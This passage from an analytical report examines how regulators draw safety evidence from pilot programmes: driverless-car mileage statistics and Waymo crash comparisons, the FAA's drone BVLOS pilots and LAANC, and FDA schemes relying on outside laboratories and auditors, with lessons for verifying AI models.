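If every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash, independently of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This is about 5% when *pn* is 3, and lower if *p* is higher, so after *n* miles with no fatal crash we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The same rule gave the limit of 3 in 10,000 for a harmless-looking test in Arizona's financial sandbox.

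Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to travel 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

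That is the best case; if one death occurred, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleet would need about 11 billion miles to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse.

California's new permit rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles. Even if a company had no crashes over that distance, its true crash rate could be as high as one per 16,700 miles. That is 30 times the rate for American drivers, who have roughly one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles per stage, and after that distance without a crash, their true rate could still be three times that of American drivers. These thresholds ensure that a company has some road experience, but the safety evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the structured safety case that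 California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes as a condition of the permits.

The 3/*n* rule depends on assumptions that rarely hold exactly. Miles driven on an empty road in good weather are weak evidence of how safely a car drives on a crowded street in fog. Software updates are a harder problem, because if an update changes how the car drives, the earlier miles are evidence about the old version. Most updates are small, so starting again from zero each time would make little sense, but there is no simple formula for how much of the old record to keep.

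The assumptions are even less realistic for AI models that people deliberately try to misuse. If a model answers 10,000 ordinary questions without giving dangerous help, the rule puts an upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers to ordinary questions. It provides very little evidence about whether the model would give in to someone who keeps rephrasing a dangerous request.

### Comparing crashes with human drivers

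Researchers can get results sooner by studying injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) calculates Waymo's crash rates from crashes reported under the Standing General Order and mileage from the company's website. It compares these rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar types of road and in the same cities.

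Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Crashes of this kind in which an airbag deployed were 91% less common. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo employees wrote it.

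Most of the dispute is about which human benchmark to use, because the choice can reverse the result. Flannagan and colleagues (2023), who worked with Cruise, counted even minor collisions in data recorded in human-driven ride-hailing cars in San Francisco and found about 65 per million miles. National police records show roughly two crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet with 20 minor collisions per million miles would look about three times as safe as the first benchmark and about ten times as dangerous as the second. Only the first comparison is fair, because driverless companies record many bumps that human drivers never report.

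Counting only injuries reduces this problem but does not remove it. NHTSA has estimated that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo's researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this. The true share may differ from city to city, but the adjustment can't explain a gap this large. Without it, the 96% reduction at intersections would still be about 94%. Airbag deployments, which the researchers did not adjust for underreporting, also show a reduction.

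Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive older cars without automatic braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. These results do not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than new cars driven by sober, attentive people, which some critics think is the right comparison.

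I find the evidence on injuries convincing for Waymo, in the places and conditions where it has driven. It doesn't automatically apply to other companies, whose cars may be much worse, or to deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death.

These comparisons were possible because NHTSA had made crash reporting compulsory and Waymo had chosen to publish its mileage. A company with a worse record could have withheld its mileage. California now requires every permit holder to report mileage, so the state will be able to calculate crash rates even for companies that would rather not publish them.

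## From flight data to a rule: the FAA's drone programmes

A regulator that has collected data still has to turn them into a rule. The FAA has had counts of drone test flights since 2015 but has struggled with this step. The rule it wants would let drones fly routinely beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS).

For now, each operator needs its own permission to fly BVLOS. The FAA granted its first exemptions for drones in 2014, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). In 2016 it adopted Part 107, the general rule for small drones, which requires the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight. An operator who wants to fly farther can apply for a waiver and must show that the flight will be safe. According to a summary in the *Audit Reports* of the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA disapproved 73% of requests for operational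 waivers in the early years and had difficulty explaining why. These waivers cover flights over people as well as BVLOS flights.

Even operators with permission usually post visual observers, people on the ground who watch for other aircraft. If one observer can cover about a mile, a five-mile delivery would need about five people, and a van would be cheaper. Companies therefore want to fly without observers. Before the FAA allows that everywhere, it needs to know whether a drone's own equipment can detect and avoid a low-flying helicopter as reliably as a drone with an observer can.

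### The test sites and the Integration Pilot Program

In 2012, Congress told the FAA to set up drone test sites. In January 2020, there was still no plan for analysing the data from the sites' roughly 15,000 flights. The sites worked largely for paying customers, who chose what to test. A drone maker might book a site to find out whether its battery lasts in the cold, which is useful to the maker but of little help to someone writing a national rule.

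The FAA could have used the same flights to answer a regulatory question if every site had recorded the same events. For example, if drones lost their radio link on 30 of the 15,000 flights, the FAA could have estimated the rate at 2 per 1,000, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 2.9. Before the flights took place, it would have needed to define a lost link and tell the sites to log each one.

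In October 2017 a presidential memorandum created the Integration Pilot Program (IPP), in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies. The FAA picked ten governments. One, a mosquito control district in Florida, withdrew for lack of money. The other nine tried drones for a wide range of uses. The Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma rebaited feral hog traps, Reno delivered defibrillators to people in cardiac arrest, and Memphis inspected airliners.

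By the time the programme ended in October 2020, participants had made more than 21,000 flights in 36 operating environments, an average of fewer than 600 per environment, according to the FAA's final report. This variety helps reveal problems, but it leaves too few flights of any one kind to measure how often rare failures occur.

The IPP produced some usable findings. The FAA concluded that parachutes built to an agreed standard are a workable way to protect people below. It developed measures for testing how well cellular networks carry a drone's control signals and tried a new procedure for assessing drone risks. It also issued its first two air carrier certificates for drone deliveries. Its noise tests were less successful because the pandemic limited them to one participant.

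The FAA found that operators seeking waivers had to build a new safety case for each place they flew. Evidence that a drone could safely inspect pipelines in Alaska did not get it approved to deliver food in San Diego. With demand rising for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the FAA concluded that approving them one at a time under Part 107 "might not be scalable".

The inspector general reviewed the IPP in April 2022 and was less positive than the FAA, finding that the results had not fully met the expectations of companies and participants. Flight Safety Foundation's *Unmet Challenges* reports that problems with planning and data requirements had hindered the work, and that the inspector general recommended new performance measures. The inspector general also found that the FAA had trouble coordinating its many offices and that staff turnover frustrated participants. The FAA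 agreed to all six recommendations. But it had started a successor programme, BEYOND, in the month the IPP ended, and the auditors warned that the same problems remained there.

Starting a new programme before there is a rule isn't necessarily a sign of failure. The FAA had written that it would use the extra time to make BVLOS flights repeatable, measure their benefits, and move from waivers to permanent rules. These aims were reasonable, but they did not specify what evidence would be enough to write the rule.

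### What BEYOND's flights could show

BEYOND began with eight of the nine IPP teams, some of which changed very little. According to the FAA's *BEYOND Lead Participants*, Virginia kept its three partners (the delivery company Wing, the insurer State Farm and the utility Dominion Energy) and all three of their projects. Keeping experienced teams saved time but meant that the FAA learned mostly from operators it already knew. The programme also had no way to replace a lead participant that dropped out.

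Sources give different totals for the programme's first phase because they count to different dates. The inspector general's June 2025 audit used a count of more than 66,000 flights, including more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, according to McNabb (2025) in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* gives final figures of 70,563 and 48,383, which match the government's current "more than 70,000" and "more than 48,000". Sources also disagree about when the phase ended. Unmanned Airspace gives 2024, which fits BEYOND's October 2020 start and four-year length, but the trade magazine FLYING gives 2025.

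The totals make BVLOS flight look more routine than it was, because operators made fewer than 763 of the 44,000 BVLOS flights, or under 2%, without a visual observer. Two of the FAA's other partnership schemes recorded 85,753 flights, 94% of them BVLOS, and all of those had observers. Across the three programmes, fewer than one BVLOS flight in 160 took place without an observer, which is the kind of operation companies most want to run.

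Even the 2% figure is uncertain. FAA records showed one operator flying BVLOS with observers, but the operator told the auditors it had flown without them. If that operator flew often, the true share could be well above 2%. The auditors also found that the FAA had assigned some operators to the wrong programme and that, in one case, its flight count did not match the participant's.

The participants together met only one of the six operational KPIs the FAA had set. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress for the inspector general's office that most participants had missed the operational targets, although the FAA had approved increasingly complex flights. One KPI required each participant to make eight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flights without an observer in one month, and more in later months. Three of the eight participants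 partially met it. Only one participant reached the larger goal of scalable BVLOS operations without observers.

Half the participants complained that the KPIs did not suit the work they had proposed. The objection is fair, since the same KPIs applied to a delivery company and a team that inspects runways. A more basic problem was that the KPIs measured how far an operator had progressed, not how safe its flights were.

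If all eight participants had made eight flights without observers every month for four years, the FAA would have had about 3,000 flights to study, not counting the later increases the target called for. Even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could have been as high as 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic that limits what California can learn from 50,000 test miles. Operators actually made at most 763 flights, so even with no collisions, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 250. At that rate, a million flights would produce nearly 4,000 collisions. These flights alone could not rule out such a high rate, though nobody believes drones are that dangerous.

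Flights with observers can still test the drone's own detection equipment. An operator can log every crewed aircraft that the observer sees and whether the drone detected it in time. If observers saw a crewed aircraft on one flight in 100, 44,000 flights would produce 440 encounters. A system that missed none of them would probably miss fewer than 1 in 140 in future. The FAA would learn much more about removing observers from this record than from the total number of flights, without exposing anyone to extra risk.

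### How the data got lost between offices

The FAA intended to use BEYOND's data to help write rules. Its *Supporting Statement A*, filed to get permission to collect the data, described the submissions as "not statistical in nature" but said they would help inform policy and standards for BVLOS flight. In this kind of filing, the phrase means that the agency is not drawing a sample. This limits the results, because data from volunteers are subject to selection effects.

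The FAA began the programme before its reporting form was ready. The form in the FAA's *BEYOND Final Report* dates from May 2021, seven months after the launch, and still has a placeholder for its Paperwork Reduction Act approval number. It asked participants how the public had reacted to the drones, including how many enquiries they had received and how they had handled complaints.

The agency later stopped collecting information on community engagement and on social and economic benefits. Its rulemaking team had decided it no longer needed the benefits data. Although dropping unused measures is usually good practice because it saves participants work, the FAA had concluded from the IPP that identifying these impacts was important for rulemaking, and had made measuring them a priority for the years ahead. The inspector general also worried that, without the community data, the agency would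 not know how far people living under the flight paths accepted the flights.

The FAA improved its forms after advice from GAO, but nobody combined the BVLOS flight data that several offices held. The inspector general found that the agency was not using comprehensive data from across its offices to inform rulemaking. Staff also entered some of the data by hand, which may explain some of the errors the auditors found.

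The FAA agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations, including a single searchable store for BVLOS data, and planned to finish the work by 31 May 2026. The data were meant to inform a rule that the FAA had already proposed in August 2025. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, so finishing the store on 31 May would have left rule-writers less than six weeks to use the combined data.

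Divided responsibility probably did more damage than any single error. One group ran the BEYOND flights and another wrote the rule. GAO's *Drones*, an audit of the FAA's drone work, maps the offices involved and recommends a strategy with all seven elements GAO considers necessary. In March 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation as open. FAA officials told GAO that the office of the Secretary of Transportation was reviewing a revised strategy.

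Turnover made this worse. Seven of BEYOND's eight lead participants had a change of programme manager. If a company spends six months explaining to an FAA manager why its radar can replace an observer, and the manager then takes another job, the company has to start again unless someone has recorded what the FAA accepted and why. The agency also loses knowledge, since much of what it learns from a small pilot is known only to the staff who worked on it. A state office that pilots AI verification with a handful of specialists would be at least as vulnerable to turnover.

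### The traffic management pilot

Every BEYOND participant told the auditors that a lack of traffic management had held it back. Air traffic controllers can't direct thousands of small drones, so the FAA and NASA developed a system called UTM, in which private service suppliers exchange flight plans and keep drones apart automatically. The FAA tested it in a separate pilot programme.

The pilot went well technically, and the companies and agencies involved considered it a success. But the inspector general found that the FAA had not set milestones for the policies needed to put the system into use, or settled how to apply the results in the near term. Unmanned Airspace's *OIG report on FAA UTM implementation* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the FAA had "successfully completed" the pilot but had no timeline for implementation. The FAA fully accepted two of the auditors' four recommendations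 and partly accepted the other two.

A process pilot can easily stall this way. Engineers showed that suppliers could exchange the data, but then nobody was responsible for deciding who could become a supplier or what standard suppliers had to meet. The BEYOND programme depended on those decisions, so it was delayed too.

The FAA later partly solved this problem with its Near-Term Approval Process. It assesses a supplier's traffic service, and other operators that want to use the same service get a faster review. The FAA issued the first acceptance letter in May 2024. That July it allowed several companies to fly deliveries beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace in North Texas, which neither the agency nor the industry had done before.

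One of the main weaknesses of ordinary waivers is that each operator has to make its own case nearly from the beginning. Under this process, the FAA assesses a component once and reuses the result, which works because many operators use the same service in much the same way. The FAA still has to check how a particular drone responds when the service warns of a conflict, and whether the service works as well in a city as it did over suburban Texas.

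### Where the BVLOS rule stands

The proposed rule, Part 108, would replace case-by-case permission with general requirements. PolicyRisk's summary lists package delivery, farming, surveying and flight testing among the uses it would cover. Congress had ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024. In June 2025 an executive order required a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240, as PolicyRisk reports. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months after Congress's deadline.

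The executive order set a deadline of February 2026 for the final rule, and the law passed by Congress set one of 7 December 2026. On 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until a final rule takes effect, operators need waivers or exemptions.

The most contentious part of the proposal is when crewed aircraft must give way to drones. Many aircraft broadcast their position using a device called ADS-B Out, but some small planes and helicopters do not. The FAA proposed that, in certain circumstances, a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position would have to yield to a drone. This would not apply near airports and heliports, in the busier kinds of controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. In January 2026 the agency reopened public comments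 on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft visible to drones.

The Department of Transportation wrote in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) that BEYOND's first phase generated "critical" data that informed this rule, but it did not name any requirement that the data changed. Nearly all the BVLOS flights had observers, so it is hard to see how the data could have settled the dispute over right of way. To judge the right-of-way proposal, the FAA would want to know how often drones meet aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, how often the drones detect those aircraft, and whether the pilot of a small plane can see a drone in time to yield.

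The technical work is also unfinished. In February 2026 GAO recommended that the FAA set out who is responsible for ensuring that drones can communicate with, detect and avoid other aircraft, and by when. The department agreed. The FAA was therefore still working out its collision-avoidance plan five months before it sent off a rule that depends on drones avoiding other aircraft.

On 27 August 2026, seven weeks after the final rule went to the White House, the FAA announced that it would choose up to eight more governments for a second phase of BEYOND. Congress has authorised the programme until 2029. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the new phase will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, and will use different performance metrics. Because these questions are partly new, this extension is better justified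 than one that only collects more of the same flights. The new participants should also reduce the programme's dependence on a few operators, since two of the original eight accounted for 95% of its BVLOS flights.

### Did the pilots delay the rule?

Drone companies have complained about the wait for years, with reason. In testimony to Congress, Robbins, of the industry association AUVSI, listed the BVLOS rule among the areas where slow progress concerned its members. An FAA advisory committee delivered its recommendations in the UAS BVLOS ARC's *Final Report* (2022) on 10 March 2022, and the agency then took almost 41 months to publish a proposal, even though BEYOND was running for most of that time.

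The stronger version of the complaint is that the pilots themselves caused the delay, because the FAA could always answer a demand for a rule by pointing to a trial still in progress. BEYOND followed the IPP and then entered a second phase. If the complaint is right, the pilots served as the delaying tactic Jowell described.

The FAA says it had to let people fly drones before it could write sensible rules for them. Its existing rules had developed over decades for aircraft with a pilot on board. Its final report on the IPP describes an "operations first" approach, in which the agency permits some new operations through waivers and exemptions, then uses what it learns to write rules. A rule written in 2017 might have required equipment that did not exist, or permitted flights that turned out to be dangerous.

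Approved drone operations beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) grew from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The inspector general found that the waiver process had "significantly improved" during the BEYOND programme. The FAA used to take an average of two and a half years to certify a drone delivery company as an air carrier, and now takes six to eight months. FAA staff and companies evidently learned how to assess these flights, and that experience probably made the proposed rule more practical.

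But the agency's account holds only if evidence from the flights reached the people writing the rule, and the audit found serious gaps in that transfer. This finding also weakens the critics' case, because rule-writers who weren't using most of the data can't have been waiting for it. And the proposal appeared about two months after the executive order set a deadline. No agency drafts a rule of this size that quickly, so most of the text must already have existed.

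The pilot programmes may also have delayed a general rule indirectly. Waivers let the best-resourced companies start flying, which could have reduced the pressure for a rule, and they take up the time of specialists who might otherwise work on one. Neither effect is easy to measure, and AUVSI kept pressing for the rule even as approvals multiplied. Most of the delay more likely arose because the FAA had to decide how much risk and inconvenience to impose on pilots of other aircraft, and no single office was responsible for getting that decision made. More flights would not have settled the question, though better-chosen measurements would have made it easier to decide.

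On the evidence so far, the IPP and the first phase of BEYOND both stalled on general BVLOS flight, though they improved the FAA's procedures and answered some smaller technical questions. If the FAA cites flight data for specific requirements in the final rule, the judgement that they stalled should change.

### LAANC: from prototype to national service

The FAA did much better with a smaller problem. Part 107 requires a drone pilot to get permission before flying in controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports. Pilots once applied manually and could wait weeks for a reply, even for a low flight several miles from the runway. The FAA introduced the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) to address these delays.

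The FAA makes most decisions about drone flights near airports in advance. It divides the airspace around an airport into a grid and sets a maximum height for each square. If the limit in a square is 200 feet, a pilot who asks through an app to fly there at 150 feet gets permission within seconds, while a request for 300 feet has to wait for a person to review it. The FAA tried a prototype of this system at a few airports in late 2017 and extended it across the country in 2018.

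The trial tested whether software could apply the FAA's existing limits without mistakes and faster than staff could. The agency could find out quickly because each request had a correct answer. It could check approvals against the grid for errors, without waiting for a rare accident or hundreds of thousands of flights.

The FAA also already had the legal power to authorise these flights under Part 107. Its air traffic organisation handled the requests and would have less work if the system succeeded, so the people who learned from the trial could also expand it. Drone pilots had a reason to take part because they got an answer in seconds.

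LAANC addressed an easier problem, so its success does not prove that BEYOND would have succeeded with better management. LAANC also did not test whether the height limits were safe. If the FAA had set a limit too high, the software would have approved dangerous flights. An AI verification programme could similarly automate part of its work by checking that a developer has submitted every required test result, but this would not establish whether the tests were any good.

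In its report to Congress on its drone programmes, the FAA (2022) describes LAANC as "commercially-operated": pilots send their requests through apps run by private companies that have signed agreements with the agency. This arrangement helped the service grow quickly, but it also left the FAA relying on those companies to handle data securely. In *Audit Reports*, the inspector general recommends that the agency strengthen the agreements and verify that every company meets the security requirements in them.

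## Relying on outside assessors: medical device laboratories and auditors

The private apps in LAANC only apply height limits that the FAA has already set. Medical device regulators go further and rely on outsiders to test products, inspect factories and review applications. An AI verification organization would do similar work, and a regulator that accepted its verdicts would need a way to tell whether they were any good.

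### How one assessment rests on another

Suppose a company wants to sell a heart monitor that patients wear on the skin, and the FDA needs to know whether the adhesive causes an allergic reaction. A published standard describes a test on guinea pigs, and the company hires a laboratory to run it. An accreditation body has already found the laboratory competent to run this kind of test. The laboratory writes a report, which the company sends to the FDA. The FDA occasionally audits laboratories to check that such reports are trustworthy.

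This can go wrong at any point. The standard may leave out something important. For example, a skin test can't show whether the monitor detects an irregular heartbeat. The accreditation body may visit when the laboratory is working better than usual. The laboratory may test a prototype that differs from the finished product, or leave an unfavorable result out of its report. The audits may be too rare. If five of 102 laboratories were unreliable and the FDA audited four at random, it would have only about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the five.

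Somebody also has to check the accreditation bodies. FDA's *Accreditation Bodies*, a guide for organisations that want this role, describes three levels of audit. At the first, the FDA asks for the body's latest evaluation under ILAC, an international association in which accreditation bodies evaluate one another. At the second, it sends an observer to the next evaluation, and at the third it audits the body itself. The first level takes the FDA little work, but it leaves the agency relying on accreditation bodies' judgments of each other.

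### ASCA, the FDA's laboratory scheme

The FDA wrote that guide for the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). Unlike Pre-Cert, ASCA had a firm legal basis from the start, because Congress ordered the pilot in a 2017 law. The FDA launched it in September 2020.

The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Consolidated Pilot Final Report* describes how the agency relies on outside laboratories to test medical devices. FDA-recognised accreditation bodies assess the laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, and against the FDA's own specifications. A laboratory that passes then applies to the FDA for ASCA accreditation. A manufacturer that hires an accredited laboratory sends the FDA a short summary instead of the full test report. The FDA does not intend to question the laboratory's methods or results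 except during periodic audits, when the summary indicates a problem, or when other information bears on the device's safety or effectiveness.

The FDA chose standards that apply to many kinds of device and often lead its reviewers to ask manufacturers for more information. It also wanted standards with clear test methods or criteria for passing. The pilot called for five standards, but the FDA included 80: nine on biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body) and 71 on the safety and performance of electrical equipment.

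Laboratories joined readily. The scheme grew from 53 laboratories to 101 by the time it became permanent, according to MedTech Dive. By November 2023 it had 104, but the FDA had received ASCA test results from only 16 of them. A laboratory can use accreditation to attract customers even if few of them ask for an ASCA test, but a manufacturer benefits only if the FDA's review goes more smoothly.

| | Pilot, to November 2023 | Calendar year 2025 |
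|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratories at the end | 104 | 102 |
| Submissions with a summary report | 35 | 136 |
| FDA asked for the full test report | 2 (6%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| FDA found deficiencies | 13 (37%) | 7 (5%) |

Manufacturers often misunderstood the scheme's purpose. In 21 of the pilot's 35 submissions, they sent the full test report without being asked, and in 30 they forgot to mention ASCA in the cover letter.

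The deficiencies were more serious. Some were clerical, such as a missing signature, but ten were technical. In some cases the laboratory had defined the device's essential performance poorly or not at all. In others, the FDA could not tell whether the laboratory had tested the finished version of the device.

One technical deficiency was a mismatch between a summary and the full report, which the FDA could find only because it had both. If manufacturers had followed the instructions, the FDA would have seen very few full reports, and a misleading summary would have been much harder to detect.

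The FDA concluded that the pilot had "met and in some cases exceeded program expectations". It reasoned that the standards were widely used and important, that there were enough laboratories, that most of them met its expectations, and that only a minority of summaries had deficiencies. These are fair reasons to think the procedure was workable. But the agreement that set the terms of the evaluation listed the number of submissions and the acceptance rate as measures without defining what figures would count as failure. The FDA also gave no deficiency rate for ordinary submissions, so there is no baseline for the pilot's 37%.

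The pilot provided even less evidence about whether the laboratories' results were correct. The FDA did not plan to begin routine laboratory audits until 2024, after the pilot had ended. It had started auditing the five accreditation bodies, and in 2023 it found three acceptable but had not finished auditing the other two.

The evaluation wasn't due until early 2024, too late to affect Congress's decision to make the pilot permanent. A 2022 law required the FDA to end the pilot by the end of fiscal 2023 and set up a permanent programme (FDA, 2024). The change took effect on 19 September 2023, according to *ASCA Becomes a Permanent Program*, a notice from IAS, one of the accreditation bodies. When Congress made its decision, the FDA had received at most a few dozen submissions.

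### What the first laboratory audits found

ASCA has grown since then. The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* counts 82 submissions in 2024 and 136 in 2025. Of the 2025 submissions, 123 were 510(k) applications, in which a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. GAO's *Medical Devices*, published in September 2026, shows that the FDA handles about 3,500 510(k) applications a year, so roughly 3.5% used ASCA. Some of the rest would not have needed any of the tests ASCA covers.

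The fall in deficiencies from 37% to 5% is encouraging. Laboratories had probably learned how to write the summaries. Reviewers seem unlikely to have become less careful, because the FDA paired an ASCA expert with the reviewer for each submission. Part of the fall may come from how the FDA counted, since the pilot's figure included "issues" as well as deficiencies.

The audits were less encouraging. By the end of 2025, the FDA had audited four laboratories. It withdrew two from the scheme as a result, and the other two audits were still open. All four had been accredited and had passed the FDA's own review of their applications.

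The FDA's report doesn't describe the faults or explain why the agency chose these four laboratories. If it chose them because it suspected problems, the result is weak evidence about the others. With a random selection, even a cautious estimate would be that about eight of the roughly 100 laboratories would fail an audit. A regulator that wants to know how far it can trust its assessors needs to choose at least some of them for audit at random and publish how many fail.

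The industry and the FDA seem content with the scheme. The FDA says their draft agreement on user fees for 2028 to 2032 would "reinvest" in it.

### One audit for five countries

A company that sells a device in several countries may face a separate factory inspection for each. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets an approved private auditor do one inspection that covers the rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators ran it as a pilot from January 2014 to December 2016.

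The auditors came from Canada's existing scheme, in which 13 firms certified manufacturers' quality systems. To gain full recognition, an auditor had to pass a review of its application and an assessment at its head office, then carry out three audits while regulators watched, up from one in the original plan. By the end of the pilot, three of the 13 had gained full recognition and eight more had permission to do audits.

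This pilot was better designed than ASCA in one respect, because the FDA published a plan stating how the regulators would measure success and what result would count. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) gives the results.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports that follow the required format and content | Over 70% | 88% of 108 sampled |
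| Regulators reach the same conclusion about the same report | Over 80% | Dropped |
| Reports that every regulator could use for its decisions | Over 80% | 59% of 61 sampled: missed |
| Audit tasks that need correcting | Under 5% | No formal requests |
| Tasks in the assessment of auditors that need correcting | Under 25% | No formal requests |
| Length of audit compared with the calculated time | 100% to 120% | Met in 16 watched audits |
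| Share of Canadian-licensed manufacturers the auditors could cover | Over 75% | About 95% |
| Share of those manufacturers that joined | Over 10% (about 330 sites) | 161 sites: missed |

The 59% matters most, because the programme exists to produce a report that every regulator can use. Canada was not part of this test because it bases its decisions on certificates rather than audit reports. The target for the other four was stricter than it looks, because if each regulator independently found 90% of reports usable, only about 66% would be usable to all four. But one of them also missed the 80% target on its own. The FDA added that many of the failed reports became usable once the auditor supplied more information. That is reassuring, although each follow-up takes up some of the time that a single audit was supposed to save.

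The regulators' decision to stop measuring whether they agreed about a report is harder to excuse. They reasoned that they could not be expected to agree because each applied different rules, but the plan had limited this test to "common" quality requirements, which all of them shared. If regulators disagree about whether the evidence supports a finding under a shared rule, the rule or the report is unclear, and they should want to know how often that happens.

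None of the measures tested whether the private auditors missed faults that a government inspector would have found. The regulators could have tested this by sending their own inspectors to some of the same factories soon after the private audits, without showing them the first report. Watching an audit is a weaker test because auditors know when they are being watched.

The prospect of fewer inspections attracted few manufacturers to the pilot, but many more joined once a regulator said it would end its existing scheme. Only 45 sites had joined by July 2015, according to MD+DI's *Industry Participation is a Limiting Factor for MDSAP Pilot*. That December, Canada announced that it would replace its own scheme with MDSAP. The number of sites reached 161 by the end of 2016 and doubled in the next six months.

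The regulators' joint council decided that the pilot had shown the programme was viable, according to a statement quoted by the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. The FDA said it would continue to accept the audits instead of its own routine inspections. The outcome was hardly in doubt by then, because Canada had committed itself a year before the pilot ended and the programme had opened fully on 1 January 2017, six months before the final report. The targets were still useful because anyone could see that the programme went ahead after missing two of them. The regulators responded to the poor reports by revising the template and adding instructions for auditors.

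### Outside reviewers whose work the FDA repeats

The FDA has a much older scheme that gives outsiders more discretion. The FDA says Congress created it in 1997 to make 510(k) review faster and more efficient. A manufacturer can hire an accredited organisation to review its application for a low- or moderate-risk device. The organisation then sends a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision.

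The scheme has stayed small for nearly three decades. GAO reports that outside reviewers handled 617 applications from fiscal 2018 to 2025, about 2% of the total. The annual number peaked at 90 in 2021 and fell to 67 in 2025. The FDA received about $8 million to run the scheme over five years, or roughly $23,000 per application, not counting what the manufacturer pays the reviewer.

One likely reason for the low numbers is that the FDA often repeated the outsiders' reviews. It said it might have to redo all or part of a review if the outsider had applied the criteria wrongly or documented the review badly. In a statement quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Issues Cautionary Reminder to Medical Device Manufacturers*, it also said it was changing the scheme "to avoid the routine re-review" of applications. The word "routine" suggests that repetition was common, but the FDA gave no rate.

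How much time outside review saves depends on how often the FDA repeats the work. Suppose ordinary review takes 120 days. If an outside reviewer takes 50 days and the FDA needs another 20 to make its decision, the manufacturer saves 50 days. If the FDA repeats the whole review, the manufacturer waits 170 days and loses 50. On these figures, the outside route saves time on average only if the FDA repeats fewer than half of the reviews. The manufacturer pays the reviewer either way.

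Repeating reviews shows the regulator how often outsiders get the answer wrong, but a random sample would be enough for that. If the FDA repeated one review in ten and published how often it disagreed, it would learn how far to trust each organisation, and nine manufacturers in ten would keep the time they had saved.

The contrast with ASCA is probably due largely to the kind of judgment each scheme requires. A laboratory that follows a standard has a set method and often a clear threshold. A reviewer who decides whether a new surgical laser is substantially equivalent to an old one has to weigh several kinds of evidence, and two competent people may disagree. The FDA finds it easier to accept the laboratory's result without checking it. An AI verifier deciding whether a model was acceptably safe would be making a judgment more like the reviewer's.

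The FDA must audit its outside reviewers periodically, and it has done 25 audits. GAO found that the FDA had no deadline for finishing an audit or for telling the reviewer the result. A reviewer with a serious weakness could therefore keep reviewing applications for months before the FDA told it what to fix.

### When the manufacturer pays the assessor

In all these schemes, the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor. This gives the assessor a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be, because a manufacturer that gets an unwelcome result can go elsewhere next time. A laboratory that resolves every doubt against its customers will lose some of them to more lenient laboratories.

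A laboratory can also save money by not doing the work. Suppose it charges $20,000 for a test that costs $15,000 to run. If it invents the results, it saves the $15,000. If getting caught would cost it $2 million in future business, cheating is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 0.75% per report, so even a penalty this large deters cheating only if somebody checks.

Manufacturers have some reason to want honest laboratories. The FDA may refuse to authorise a device if it can't trust the data, and the manufacturer then loses far more than the price of a test. This risk helps prevent obvious fraud but does much less to prevent leniency, since a manufacturer with a doubtful product is better off with a laboratory that the FDA trusts but that isn't too strict.

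The conflict of interest comes less from manufacturers paying their assessors than from choosing them. Manufacturers also pay the FDA to review their applications, but they can't choose a more lenient reviewer. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning the assessor while the manufacturer still paid a set fee. This would make scheduling harder and might match a device with a laboratory that knows less about it. Alternatively, the regulator could let manufacturers choose their laboratory, then have a random sample of devices sent to a second laboratory that does not know the first result.

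### Copied and invented results

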